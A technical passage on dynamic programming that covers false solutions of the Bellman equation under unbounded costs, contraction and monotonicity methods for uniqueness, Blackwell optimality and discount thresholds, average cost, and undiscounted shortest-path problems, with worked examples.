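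With limited stock, a sale also changes the next state. The probability of having one unit fewer next period drops from one to zero as the seller's price rises past the rival's, so the transition probabilities are discontinuous however the customer treats equal prices. If the rival's price is part of the state and can be any number up to 20, a universally measurable ε-optimal stationary policy still exists. If the seller instead uses only whole-cent prices up to 20, there are finitely many actions, and Blackwell's theorem gives a Borel measurable stationary policy that is optimal among policies using those prices.

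## When costs are unbounded, which solution of the Bellman equation is the right one?

Suppose the state is a number x, which moves to x/β in every period at no cost. Then J* = 0, but J(x) = k|x| solves the Bellman equation for every number k, because β·k|x/β| = k|x|. Only k = 0 gives a bounded function, as in the earlier example with states 0, 1, 2, …, but when costs are unbounded, J* may be unbounded too.

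For example, if a firm's cost is x this period and grows by 4% a period, and β = 0.9, its total discounted cost is x(1 + 0.936 + 0.936² + …) = 15.625x, which has no upper limit as x varies. The equation J(x) = x + 0.9 J(1.04x) also has the solutions 15.625x + kx^p for every k, where p ≈ 2.69 solves 0.9 × 1.04^p = 1.

A policy that is greedy for a false solution can also be far from optimal. Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero give an example in *Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to the Bellman Equation*, restated here in terms of costs. In state x the controller picks the next state y between 0 and 2x and pays 2x − y. We can read x as a debt that doubles before it falls due, and y as new borrowing. A borrower who always borrows 2x never pays anything, so J* = 0. But if β is above 1/2, J(x) = 2x is also a solution. Under this J, borrowing y saves y now but adds 2βy later, which is more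 than y, so the greedy policy pays off the whole debt at once, at a cost of 2x. A stationary policy can therefore be greedy for its own cost without being optimal, which cannot happen when costs are bounded.

Capping the debt does not help find J*. Under any cap, however high, the borrower has to pay eventually, paying at once is cheapest, and the optimal cost is 2x. A small fee has the same effect. If the borrower owes 2.01x but can still borrow only 2x, rolling the debt over costs 0.01x, 0.02x, 0.04x and so on, and the discounted sum is infinite.

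### What singles out J*

Let J be any solution of the Bellman equation. For every policy and every n,

J(s) ≤ E[ Σ β^t c(s_t,a_t) ] + β^n E[J(s_n)], with the sum over t < n,

provided that these expectations exist, and the two sides are equal if the policy is greedy for J. The last term is the settlement price at date n. If it vanishes as n grows, the right-hand side becomes the policy's full cost. This gives two conditions.

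- If the limit of β^n E[J(s_n)] is not positive under any policy with a finite cost, then J ≤ J*.
- If the limit is not negative under a greedy policy for J, that policy costs at most J, so J ≥ J*.

When both conditions hold, J = J* and the greedy policy is optimal. Economists call these transversality conditions. In the opening example, β^t J(x_t) equals k|x| at every date, so a positive k violates the first condition and a negative k violates the second. In the debt example, the false solution 2x satisfies the second condition because the greedy policy leaves no debt after one payment. But it violates the first because β^t J(x_t) = 2(2β)^t x grows without limit if the borrower keeps rolling the debt over.

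Checking every policy separately would be laborious, so the usual approach is to restrict J to a set of functions whose discounted expected value at the state reached after n steps tends to zero as n grows, whatever the policy.

### Weighted norms

One remedy is the weighted sup norm mentioned earlier. For a positive weight w(s), it is

‖J‖_w = sup over s of |J(s)|/w(s).

Suppose that we can list the states and that there are numbers C and λ, with λ < 1, such that for every state and action

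|c(s,a)| ≤ C w(s) and β Σ P(s'|s,a) w(s') ≤ λ w(s).

Costs may then grow without limit, but no faster than w, and the discounted expected weight has to shrink whatever the controller does.

Under these conditions T is a contraction with factor λ. Since |TJ| ≤ (C + λ‖J‖_w) w, TJ has finite norm whenever J does. The rest of the proof is the same as for bounded costs, with dw in place of the constant d. If d = ‖J − J'‖_w, then J ≤ J' + dw, so TJ ≤ TJ' + λdw by the condition on w, and exchanging J and J' gives ‖TJ − TJ'‖_w ≤ λd. Dividing by w turns functions with finite norm into bounded functions, so the set of functions with finite norm is complete, and Banach's theorem gives exactly one solution in it. This solution is J*, because β^t E[w(s_t)] ≤ λ^t w(s) under every policy, so β^t E[J(s_t)] tends to zero for every J with finite norm.

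For the firm, w(x) = x gives λ = 0.936, and w(x) = x² gives λ = 0.973. So 15.625x is the only solution that grows no faster than x². The weight x^2.69 would give λ = 1, as would |x| in the opening example.

Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, instead assumed that the expected reward in the next period minus the reward in this one stays within fixed bounds. For problems with countably many states and actions, he proved that an ε-optimal stationary policy then exists for every ε > 0, and an optimal one exists if there are finitely many actions. Suppose a workshop pays 1 per period for each broken machine in its queue. One more machine arrives every period, and the workshop repairs none, one or two at a bounded cost. The total cost per period has no upper limit, but it changes by only a bounded amount from one period to the next.

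A weight also works here, but the choice of weight determines whether T is a contraction in a single step. With n machines waiting and β = 0.9, the weight 1 + n does not give a one-step contraction, because from an empty queue the discounted weight can rise from 1 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Over 34 periods, however, discounting outweighs the growth of the queue, so T³⁴ is a contraction. The weight 20 + n gives a contraction in a single step, with λ = 0.9 × 21/20 = 0.945. In the literature, Steven Lippman gave conditions for Denardo's contraction over several steps, and *A Note on Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* replaced them with weaker conditions that imply a contraction in one step. Ma and Stachurski (2019), in *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below*, trace the weighted norm itself to a 1977 paper by Jaap Wessels, and its use in economics to John Boyd in 1990.

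The method can require a lower β than the problem does. For the debt with a fee, the natural weight 1 + x works only if β < 1/2, although the problem still has a good solution for larger β. The method also fails if the costs of the actions available in a single state are unbounded, because then no finite w(s) bounds them.

### Local contractions

Instead of choosing one scale for the whole state space, Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero compare functions on one bounded region at a time. Their problems are deterministic, with continuous costs and with compact sets of available next states that change continuously with the current state. They cover the state space with larger and larger compact sets K_1, K_2, …, and let d_j(J,J') be the largest difference between J and J' on K_j. T is a k-local contraction if

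d_j(TJ,TJ') ≤ β_j d_{j+k}(J,J') for every j,

where each β_j is below one and k is 0 or 1.

The case k = 0 arises when the system can never leave K_j. The problem restricted to each K_j is then bounded. J* is the only solution among all continuous functions, however fast they grow, because no path leads to the distant states where a false solution would have to be large. For example, if an economy cannot sustain capital above some level, we can choose each K_j to contain every capital stock that the economy can reach from it.

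The case k = 1 arises when the system can move from K_j at most to K_{j+1}. Choose a number r > 1 with βr < 1 and define the distance d = Σ r^(−j) d_j. Then

d(TJ,TJ') ≤ β Σ r^(−j) d_{j+1}(J,J') ≤ βr d(J,J'),

so T is a contraction among functions for which these sums converge. For this to cover J*, the lowest one-period cost must not grow too fast from one set to the next. If m_j is its largest absolute value on K_j, the series Σ r^(−j) m_j has to converge. In the opening example we can take K_j to be the interval from −β^(−j) to β^(−j). The false solution k|x| reaches |k|β^(−j) there, and Σ (βr)^(−j) diverges, so the theorem excludes it.

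In 2010 V. Filipe Martins-da-Rocha and Yiannis Vailakis extended the idea to families with uncountably many distances, where a rule pairs each distance with a larger one. Random shocks add a difficulty, because a single shock may carry the state out of any bounded set. Rincón-Zapatero (2019), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to the Stochastic Bellman Equation*, replaces the factors β_j with an operator Λ that acts on the whole family of distances. The main condition is that r_0 + Λr_0 + Λ²r_0 + … be finite, where the list r_0 bounds the distances between some starting function and its image under T. With a single distance and Λ equal to multiplication by β, the result is Banach's theorem. Ma and Stachurski call the local method "ingenious and elegant" but relatively technical, and suspect that its technicality has slowed its adoption by applied economists.

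### Upper and lower bounds

Kamihigashi (2013), in *Elementary Results on Solutions to the Bellman Equation of Dynamic Programming*, does without distances and continuity altogether. The theorem concerns deterministic problems and needs two functions G ≤ H that T moves inwards, so that TG ≥ G and TH ≤ H. It also needs their discounted values to vanish in the harmful direction:

- lim inf β^t G(s_t) ≥ 0 along every feasible path;
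- lim sup β^t H(s_t) ≤ 0 along every feasible path whose total cost is not infinite.

Then J* lies between G and H, it is the only solution there, and TⁿH decreases to J* in every state.

The proof uses only monotonicity. Because T preserves order, it maps every function between G and H to another one between them. Let F be the state-by-state supremum of all functions J in this range with J ≤ TJ. One such function is G. Each such J satisfies J ≤ TJ ≤ TF, so F ≤ TF. Applying T again gives TF ≤ T(TF), so TF also belongs to the collection and therefore TF ≤ F. Hence F = TF. This result is a case of the Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem.

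Let F be any solution between G and H. Along a path with a finite cost, F(s_0) is at most the cost of the first n periods plus β^n H(s_n), so F ≤ J*. For any ε > 0, the controller can take actions that are nearly greedy for F and keep the cost of the first n periods plus β^n G(s_n) at or below F(s_0) + ε, so J* ≤ F + ε. Therefore, every solution between G and H equals J*.

Under such weak assumptions, the theorem does not show that J* is continuous, and it guarantees convergence only from H and only state by state.

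### The growth model

In a standard model of economic growth, capital k produces output Ak^a, with A > 0 and 0 < a < 1. The planner chooses how much of it to keep as next period's capital k', and people consume the rest. The cost is minus the logarithm of consumption. It is easier to work with V = −J, the highest discounted utility, which satisfies

V(k) = max over k' of { log(Ak^a − k') + βV(k') }.

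Utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, even if capital is plentiful, so no weight bounds the cost of every action.

Try V(k) = E + D log k. Setting the derivative with respect to k' to zero gives 1/(Ak^a − k') = βD/k', so the planner saves the share βD/(1+βD) of output. Substituting this back and collecting the terms in log k gives D = a(1 + βD), and therefore

D = a/(1 − aβ).

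The saved share is then aβ, and the remaining terms give

E = [ log(A(1−aβ)) + (aβ/(1−aβ)) log(aβA) ] / (1−β).

With a = 0.3 and β = 0.9, the slope D is 0.41 and the planner saves 27% of output in every period, whether the economy is rich or poor.

A guess that solves the equation might still be a false solution. To check it with Kamihigashi's theorem, let G and H both be the guess J = −V. T leaves them unchanged, so only the two limits need checking. Capital never exceeds the larger of k_0 and A^(1/(1−a)), so J(k_t) has a lower bound along every path and the first limit holds. The second limit can fail, because a planner can run capital down so fast that β^t J(k_t) does not vanish. Consumption cannot exceed output, so the cost at date t is at least −log A − a log k_t. On such a path the discounted costs therefore do not tend to zero either, and their total is infinite. The theorem does not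 require the second limit to hold on paths with infinite total cost, a refinement that Kamihigashi credits to Cuong Le Van and Lisa Morhaim. The guess is therefore J*, and saving the share aβ is optimal.

The same approach works when production is discontinuous. In one of Kamihigashi's examples, output per unit of capital jumps from θ_1 to a higher rate θ_2 once capital reaches a threshold. Solving the model with θ_1 everywhere gives an upper bound on cost, and solving it with θ_2 everywhere gives a lower bound. Both bounds have a slope of magnitude 1/(1−β) in log k, and they differ by the constant log(θ_2/θ_1)/(1−β)², whose discounted value tends to zero. The theorem also covers increasing returns, with a above 1, as long as aβ < 1. For example, at a = 1.1 and β = 0.9, the planner saves 99% of output under the formula.

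### Valuing the position after the decision

Ma and Stachurski deal with rewards that are unbounded below by rewriting the Bellman equation for a different function. Let R(s,a) = β Σ P(s'|s,a) J(s') be the discounted later cost once the controller has chosen action a. Then J(s) is the minimum of c(s,a) + R(s,a), and eliminating J gives

R(s,a) = β Σ P(s'|s,a) min over a' of { c(s',a') + R(s',a') }.

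The averaging over next states now comes after the minimisation, and it can make R bounded although J is not.

Suppose a saver cannot borrow, and consuming x costs 1/x − 1. Income is 1 or 0.5 with equal probability in each period, and β = 0.9. With wealth of 0.01, the saver incurs a cost of at least 99 this period, and J goes to infinity as wealth approaches zero. But next period's wealth includes new income. Spending just that income each period costs 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5, so R is at most 0.9 × 0.5/(1−0.9) = 4.5. No period's cost is below −1, so R is at least −9.

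On bounded functions the new operator is a contraction with factor β, for the same reasons as T in the bounded case. Ma and Stachurski prove that its fixed point yields J*. When greedy policies exist, a stationary policy is optimal if and only if its action minimises c + R in every state. The main condition is that the expected cost of next period's lowest-cost action has an upper bound independent of the current state and action. Ma and Stachurski also add a weight to allow for rewards that are unbounded above, and apply the method to job search and to a country's decision to default on its debt.

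The method does not cover the growth model above, because a planner who saves almost nothing is certain to have almost no output next period, and no new income arrives to keep the cost bounded.

### Costs of one sign

If costs are never negative, every nonnegative solution J is at least J*, because β^n E[J(s_n)] cannot be negative. J* is therefore the smallest nonnegative solution, and any other, such as 2x in the debt example, lies above it. Bertsekas shows that in this case a stationary policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy for J*. If β < 1, there is also an ε-optimal stationary policy for every ε > 0, however fast the costs grow.

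Another result in Bertsekas's book, from joint work with Huizhen Yu, is that J* is the only nonnegative solution that is at most a constant multiple of J*. This is because β^n E[J*(s_n)] cannot exceed the discounted cost after date n, which tends to zero as n grows under any policy with a finite cost. So if we can show that J* lies between x² and 10x², it is the only solution in that range.

If costs are never positive, so that the controller collects rewards, J* is the largest nonpositive solution. A stationary policy is now optimal if and only if it is greedy for its own cost, and being greedy for J* is not enough. The following problem shows how badly a policy that is greedy for J* can do. In state n the controller can either collect a prize of 0.9^(−n) × n/(n+1), which ends the process, or wait and move to state n+1. With β = 0.9, a prize collected in state m is worth 0.9^(−n) × m/(m+1)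 when discounted back to state n. As m grows, this value approaches 0.9^(−n) but never reaches it, so J*(n) = −0.9^(−n).

The only greedy policy for J* always waits and never collects anything. A stationary policy that collects in some state n falls short of the optimum there by 0.9^(−n)/(n+1), which is at least 0.258 for every n. So no stationary policy is within 0.25 of optimal from every starting state. A Markov policy can achieve this or any smaller positive tolerance, because the state and the date together determine the starting state, and the controller can wait longer when that state was higher. Discounting alone therefore does not make stationary policies sufficient when rewards are unbounded.

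With nonnegative costs, the functions Tⁿ0 increase with n, but their limit can be below J*. Kamihigashi's example is essentially the following, with β = 0.9. A controller can pay 0.5 in every period, which costs 5 in total, or switch to one of infinitely many contracts. Contract i is free in the period of signing and for the next i periods, and then costs 0.9^(−i) in every period forever. Each contract has a present value of 9, so the controller should keep paying 0.5. But over any n periods, the controller can pay nothing by signing a contract whose charges begin later, so Tⁿ0 is zero in the initial state for every n. Restarting the iteration from the limit of Tⁿ0 does lead to J*, because the limit already has the correct cost of each contract.

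Bertsekas gives a compactness condition that excludes such cases. For every state and every bound, the actions whose n-period cost stays within that bound must form a compact set for all large enough n. The condition always holds when there are finitely many actions. Under this condition, iteration from zero converges to J*, and an optimal stationary policy exists.

### False solutions in learned controllers

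Engineers often use quadratic costs, which are unbounded. Suppose the next state is x' = x + u, where u is the control, the cost per period is x² + u², and β = 0.9. For J(x) = px², the Bellman equation reduces to 0.9p² − 0.8p − 1 = 0, so p is 1.59 or −0.70. The greedy policy for the first solution multiplies x by 0.41 in every period, while the policy for the second multiplies it by 2.70, so the state and the costs grow without bound.

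The number of such solutions rises quickly with the number of state variables. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) shows that, under standard conditions, the Bellman equation for a linear system with n state variables has at least (2n)!/(n!)² solutions, and that only one of them keeps the system stable. That is at least 6 solutions for n = 2 and 184,756 for n = 10.

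They then trained a neural network on 10,000 points in a square to solve a two-dimensional, undiscounted problem of this kind in continuous time. Its mean squared error in the equation fell below 0.0001, but it had found an unstable solution, up to an added constant, and its policy sent the system off to infinity. You and colleagues attribute the multiple solutions to continuous state spaces, but the equation would still have a unique bounded solution on such a space if costs were bounded. The difficulty comes from unbounded costs and from paths that leave the square containing all the training points.

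Their remedy is a network whose output is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, whatever its parameters. In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart and of a drone, a standard network and the new one both reduced the error in the equation, but only the new one reliably produced stable controllers. The design suits systems that should settle at a fixed point, but You and colleagues note that it does not suit walking, where the aim is a repeating cycle. Rawat warns more generally that reinforcement learning can settle on a suboptimal policy without any sign that something is wrong.

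A positive solution of the Bellman equation can also differ from the optimal cost. If x' = 2x + u and the only cost is u², then J = 0 and J = 2.89x² both solve the equation for β = 0.9. The optimal cost is zero because setting u = 0 incurs no cost, although x then doubles in every period. The second solution belongs to a policy that uses nonzero u to bring x back towards zero. A network constrained to be positive would learn this second solution. An engineer may well prefer its policy, but then the cost function should include a penalty for large x.

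## What happens as the discount factor approaches one, or reaches it?

Repairing the worn machine costs 8 now and saves money later, so it pays only if later costs carry enough weight. Starting from a worn machine, always repairing costs 8(1−0.8β)/((1−β)(1+0.2β)) and always running costs 2/(1−β). Repairing is therefore cheaper exactly when

8(1−0.8β) < 2(1+0.2β),

which simplifies to 6.8β > 6, or β > 15/17 ≈ 0.882. In terms of interest, the owner should repair if the rate is below 2/15, or 13.3% per period. Under either policy the cost from good is 0.2β/(1−0.8β) times the cost from worn, so the threshold is the same for an owner who starts with a good machine.

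As β approaches one, both costs grow without limit, but repairing remains the better choice. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal for all β < 1 close enough to one.

### Blackwell's theorem

A stationary policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some β₀ < 1, it is optimal for every discount factor β between β₀ and 1. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

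The proof starts from the formula J_μ = (I − βP_μ)⁻¹c_μ, whose entries are the costs of the stationary policy μ from each state. By Cramer's rule, each entry is a ratio of two determinants that are polynomials in β, so it is a rational function of β, as in the machine example. The difference between two of these costs is also rational, so it is zero either for every β or at only finitely many values. For the machine, the cost of running minus the cost of repairing is (6.8β − 6)/((1−β)(1+0.2β)), which is zero only at β = 15/17.

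There are finitely many pairs of deterministic stationary policies and finitely many states, so there is a last value β̄ < 1 at which any of these differences crosses zero. Let μ be an optimal stationary policy for some β between β̄ and one. No other stationary policy has a lower discounted cost than μ at this β, and since no difference changes sign between β̄ and one, the same holds throughout that range. For each β some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, so μ is optimal among all policies for every β in the range.

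The same argument shows that the interval from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many pieces, each with a single stationary policy that is optimal throughout it. *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg, 1985) computes the pieces for a taxicab problem from Howard's book, with three states and two actions in each. State 2 pays about twice as much as the others. In every state, the first action pays more immediately, while the second leads to state 2 with a probability of at least 3/4. For β below 0.14, the first action is optimal in every state. The second action becomes optimal in state 2 when β reaches 0.14, in state 3 at 0.52 and in state 1 at 0.79, and it remains optimal in all three states for larger β.

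A policy can also be optimal, stop being optimal and become optimal again as β rises. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, the controller makes one choice among three plans:

- Plan 1 earns 1 immediately.
- Plan 2 earns 6 in the next period and loses 8 in the one after, which is worth 6β − 8β².
- Plan 3 earns 8/3 in the next period and loses 16/9 in the one after.

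Plan 2 is optimal for β between 1/4 and 1/2, and plan 1 is optimal everywhere else. Plan 3 is worth at most 1, which it reaches only at β = 3/4, where it ties with plan 1. Solving the problem at exactly β = 3/4 could therefore produce plan 3, although only plan 1 is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the optimal policy can alternate between two policies any number of times, switching at any chosen values of β.

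### Long-run average cost

Total costs become infinite as β approaches one, but (1−β)J usually has a finite limit. For the machine, it tends to 8 × 0.2/1.2 = 4/3 if the owner always repairs and equals 2 if the owner always runs a worn machine. These are the long-run average costs per period. With repairs, a good machine lasts five periods on average and then needs one period of repair, so the owner pays 8 every six periods on average.

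To see why the limit is an average, let S_n be a policy's expected undiscounted cost over the first n periods. Regrouping the discounted sum gives

(1−β)J = Σ (1−β)² n β^(n−1) × S_n/n, summed over n = 1, 2, 3, ….

Let J be a policy's expected discounted cost and S_n its expected total cost over the first n periods. Then (1−β)J is a weighted average of the averages S_n/n, with weights (1−β)² n β^(n−1) that add up to one. As β approaches one, the weight on each fixed n goes to zero, so the weight shifts to long horizons. If S_n/n converges, as it always does under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, then (1−β)J converges to the same limit.

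A Blackwell optimal policy therefore also has the lowest long-run average cost among all stationary policies. *On the Convergence of the Average Expected Return in Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1974) extends this to every policy. Let V_n be the minimum undiscounted cost over n periods. Hordijk proves that V_n/n has the same limit as (1−β)J*. No policy can cost less than V_n over n periods, so none can have a long-run average cost below this limit.

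The proof uses a different contraction for each n:

(U_n f)(s) = min over a of { c(s,a)/n + (1 − 1/n) Σ P(s'|s,a) f(s') }.

This operator turns V_{n−1}/(n−1) into V_n/n, and its fixed point is (1−β)J* for β = 1 − 1/n. Let e_n be the distance between V_n/n and that fixed point. Since one Blackwell optimal policy gives J* for all β near one, (1−β)J* is a smooth function of β there, and the fixed point moves by at most k/(n(n−1)) from one n to the next, for some constant k. Hence

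e_n ≤ (1 − 1/n)(e_{n−1} + k/(n(n−1))), or n e_n ≤ (n−1) e_{n−1} + k/n.

So n e_n grows no faster than log n, and e_n goes to zero.

A policy with the lowest average cost need not be Blackwell optimal. Suppose a repair costs 12 instead of 8. Always repairing and always running both cost 2 per period on average. But starting from worn, the total discounted cost of always repairing is higher by 10/(1+0.2β), which is about 8.33 when β is near one. This difference does not affect the long-run average because it stays finite as β approaches one.

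Arthur Veinott defined a series of criteria in 1969 that take such differences into account. For a small interest rate ρ, the cost of a stationary policy is a series in powers of ρ. If repairs cost 8, always repairing a machine that starts out worn costs

4/(3ρ) + 62/9 + (terms that vanish as ρ goes to zero).

The coefficient of 1/ρ is the average cost. One can minimise this coefficient first, then the constant term among the remaining policies, then the coefficient of ρ, and so on. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) describes these criteria as steps between average-cost optimality and Blackwell optimality. With n states, continuing up to the coefficient of ρ^(n−2) is enough for Blackwell optimality.

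### How close to one is close enough?

Blackwell's theorem doesn't give the value of β beyond which the best choice stops changing. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number such that, for every larger β below one, the optimal stationary policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones. It is 15/17 for the machine. In the example with three plans, plan 1 is optimal from β = 1/2 onwards, but the tie with plan 3 raises the Blackwell discount factor to 3/4. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier authors often overlooked this difference. The Blackwell discount factor matters in practice because someone who knows it, or any upper bound on it below one, can find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem.

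Such a bound cannot depend on the number of states alone. If a repair costs R, the machine's threshold is (R−2)/(0.8R+0.4), which is 0.882 for R = 8, 0.9998 for R = 11.99, and approaches one as R approaches 12. A bound must therefore also depend on how finely the costs and probabilities can vary. Suppose there are n states, costs are whole numbers no larger than W in absolute value, and every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. For the machine, n = 2, W = 8 and M = 5.

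Andersson and Miltersen derived an early bound of this kind in 2009, for two-player games that include MDPs as a special case. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive one for MDPs directly. They write the equation J_μ(s) = J_μ'(s) as a polynomial equation in β with whole-number coefficients, and show that β = 1 is a root. A theorem from number theory gives a minimum distance between different roots of such a polynomial, so the last crossing must be at least that far below one. The distance is tiny for the machine, where the bound places the threshold below 1 − 2.6 × 10⁻²¹.

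In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) obtain much better bounds by working with the interest rate ρ and comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy is optimal if no change of action in a single state would improve it. The threshold must then be an interest rate at which one of these changes makes no difference. Multiplying out the denominators in that condition gives a polynomial in ρ of degree at most n−1 with whole-number coefficients. For the machine, the polynomial is 4 − 30ρ, up to a constant factor, with root 2/15.

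A bound due to Cauchy then shows that if no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, no positive root is smaller than 1/(2H). Dividing out any power of ρ leaves a nonzero constant term, which is therefore at least 1 in absolute value. If ρ < 1/(2H), the other terms add up to at most H(ρ + ρ² + …) = Hρ/(1−ρ) in absolute value, which is less than 1, so they cannot cancel the constant term.

**Random transitions.** Write ρ_B for the interest rate that corresponds to the Blackwell discount factor, and let B be the number of ways to choose half of n+1 objects, rounding down. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that

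ρ_B ≥ 1/(4 W M^(n−1) B).

For the machine, B = 3 and the bound is 1/480, so any β above 480/481, or about 0.998, is close enough to one. Halving all costs and then subtracting 2 from each doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it reduces W to 2 and lowers the threshold for β to 120/121, or about 0.992.

The factor M^(n−1) is unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues show this with an example in which a controller can stay in the initial state for free or pay for a chance to enter a chain of states. At every step the process advances with probability 1/M and otherwise returns to the start. The last state earns 1 per period forever. If the controller is patient enough, paying is worthwhile however small the chance of reaching the last state. With ten states, M = 10 and an entry price of 1, the process has to advance nine times in a row, and paying is worthwhile only if the interest rate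 is below about one in a billion. The general bound for problems of this size is about one in 1.8 trillion. The remaining gap comes from the factor B, and Allamigeon and colleagues describe closing it as an important open problem.

**Deterministic transitions.** If every action leads to a single known state, then M = 1 and the chain example no longer works. For a fixed W, Allamigeon and colleagues show that 1/ρ_B is at most about exp(c√n log n), which grows more slowly than the general formula with M = 1, where the value roughly doubles with each additional state. They also construct problems for infinitely many n in which 1/ρ_B exceeds W exp(c'(n log n)^(1/3)). Here c and c' are constants. The worst case therefore grows faster than any power of n, but its exact growth rate is unknown.

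In the constructed problems, the decision maker chooses between staying put for free and going round a loop of states with costs c_0, c_1, …, c_h. Going round is worthwhile when c_0 + c_1β + … + c_hβ^h is negative, so the threshold is the largest root of this polynomial below one. Asking how close the Blackwell discount factor can be to one therefore leads to asking how close to one a polynomial with small whole-number coefficients can have a root.

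Gaubert and colleagues had already used some of these methods in their 2025 paper. One of its bounds relied on a published number-theoretic theorem that omitted a necessary condition, and Allamigeon and colleagues supply a corrected version. Both papers prove their bounds for two-player games in which only one player acts in each state.

### Finding a Blackwell optimal policy

Polynomial-time methods can find a Blackwell optimal policy in a finite MDP. Grand-Clément and Petrik find one by solving the linear programme for a single β above their bound. The bound is extremely close to one, but the number of digits needed to write it down grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and so does the running time of the best general linear programming methods. Methods whose running time grows in proportion to 1/(1−β) would be impractically slow at such a β.

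O'Sullivan and Veinott (2017), in a paper on finding such policies in polynomial time, work through the powers of ρ one at a time instead. For each power, they solve three smaller problems, which can be written as linear programmes. If each action leads to at most one state, the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the number of digits in the costs. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg's method does not need a numerical β either. It runs the simplex method with rational functions of ρ in place of numbers, and treats a function as positive if it is positive for all sufficiently small ρ. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that no good bound on its running time is known. For the two-player games, Allamigeon and colleagues list a polynomial-time method as an open question.

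### The blackmailer's dilemma

Blackwell called the case β = 1 "substantially more difficult" and approached it through values of β below one. If β equals one, there may be no finite optimal cost, and an optimal policy may have to change with time.

In a classic example from Bertsekas, a blackmailer demands an amount a in every period, where 0 < a ≤ 1. The victim pays, then with probability a² refuses all further demands. If the blackmailer always demands the same amount, the expected total V satisfies V = a + (1−a²)V, so V = 1/a. Demanding 0.1 earns an expected total of 10, because the payments last 100 periods on average, and demanding 0.01 earns 100. No constant demand is best, because halving the demand always doubles the expected total.

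The blackmailer can do better still by lowering the demand over time. Suppose the demand at date t is 1/(t+2), so the demands are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The probability that the victim is still paying at date t is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t+1)²) = (t+2)/(2(t+1)),

which never falls below 1/2. The expected payment at date t is therefore 1/(2(t+1)), and the expected total is ½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. A policy that depends on the date thus earns infinitely more than any stationary one. It takes a very long time to show its advantage, however. Its expected earnings pass the 10 that a constant demand of 0.1 earns only after about 270 million periods.

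For each constant demand a, T_μ is a contraction with factor 1−a². This factor approaches one as a approaches zero, so T is not a contraction, and the Bellman equation has no finite solution.

With β < 1, a constant demand earns

V = a/(1 − β + βa²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − β + βa² = 2βa², so the best constant demand is

a = √((1−β)/β),

as long as this is at most 1, which requires β ≥ 1/2. This is the square root of the interest rate. At β = 0.9 the best demand is 1/3, and it earns 5/3. The corresponding J = −V solves the Bellman equation, and T is now a contraction with factor β. So no other policy does better, including those that lower the demand over time.

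As β approaches one, the best demand falls towards zero. It is about 0.10 at β = 0.99 and about 0.01 at β = 0.9999. No single demand stays best for all β close to one, so there is no Blackwell optimal policy. The theorem does not apply here because it requires finitely many actions. If the blackmailer can only demand whole cents, a demand of a beats a larger demand of b exactly when the interest rate is below ab. A demand of 0.01 is therefore best whenever the rate is below 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. It remains optimal at β = 1, where it earns 100.

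Bertsekas also describes a variant in which no policy is optimal, whether stationary or not. The victim refuses a demand of a with probability a, paying nothing in that period, and otherwise pays a. Demanding the same a every period earns an expected total of 1−a, which approaches 1 as a shrinks but never reaches it. The optimal cost is −1, but every J ≤ −1 solves the Bellman equation.

### Problems that end

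Some undiscounted problems still have a unique solution and an optimal stationary policy. The main examples are stochastic shortest path problems, in which the controller tries to reach a final state at the lowest expected cost. The process then stays in that state at no further cost. A stationary policy is proper if it reaches the final state with probability one from every starting state, and improper otherwise.

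Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is proper, and every period before the end costs at least some ε > 0. An improper policy then has infinite cost from some state. Let J be any finite solution of the Bellman equation that is zero in the final state, and let μ be greedy for J. As in the discounted case, for any policy started at s, J(s) is at most the expected cost of the first n periods plus E[J(s_n)], with equality for μ.

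J takes only finitely many values, so E[J(s_n)] stays within fixed bounds, and so does the cost of μ. Because every period costs at least ε, μ must reach the final state in a finite expected number of periods. So E[J(s_n)] goes to zero and J = J_μ. Any other policy with a finite cost must also reach the final state, so its cost is at least J(s). Hence J = J*, and the stationary policy μ is optimal. A finite solution exists because J* solves the equation when costs are nonnegative, and J* is finite because there is a proper policy.

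Bertsekas's book extends the result to costs of either sign if some policy is proper and every improper stationary policy has infinite cost from some state.

If all stationary policies are proper, T is a contraction even without discounting. Let w(s) be the largest expected number of periods that any policy can take to reach the end from s, and let L be the largest of these numbers. For every action,

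Σ P(s'|s,a) w(s') ≤ w(s) − 1 ≤ (1 − 1/L) w(s),

where the sum leaves out the final state. This is the condition for a contraction in the weighted norm, with factor 1 − 1/L. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* uses a contraction of this kind to extend its results to undiscounted problems. If the process stops with probability 1−β in every period, then L = 1/(1−β) and the factor is β, as in an ordinary discounted problem.

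In problems that always end by a fixed time, the total cost of each policy is continuous in β up to and including one. A Blackwell optimal policy is therefore also optimal without discounting, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves. For a finite collection of such problems, a β above their largest threshold works for all of them.

The cost of never ending the process is crucial. Suppose the owner does not discount, and can either pay 30 to dispose of a worn machine, which ends the process, or leave it idle at a cost of c per period. Running the machine still costs 2 per period and repairing it still costs 8. If c is at most 2, the Bellman equation for the worn state reduces to w = min{30, c + w}, which is essentially a one-state example from Bertsekas.

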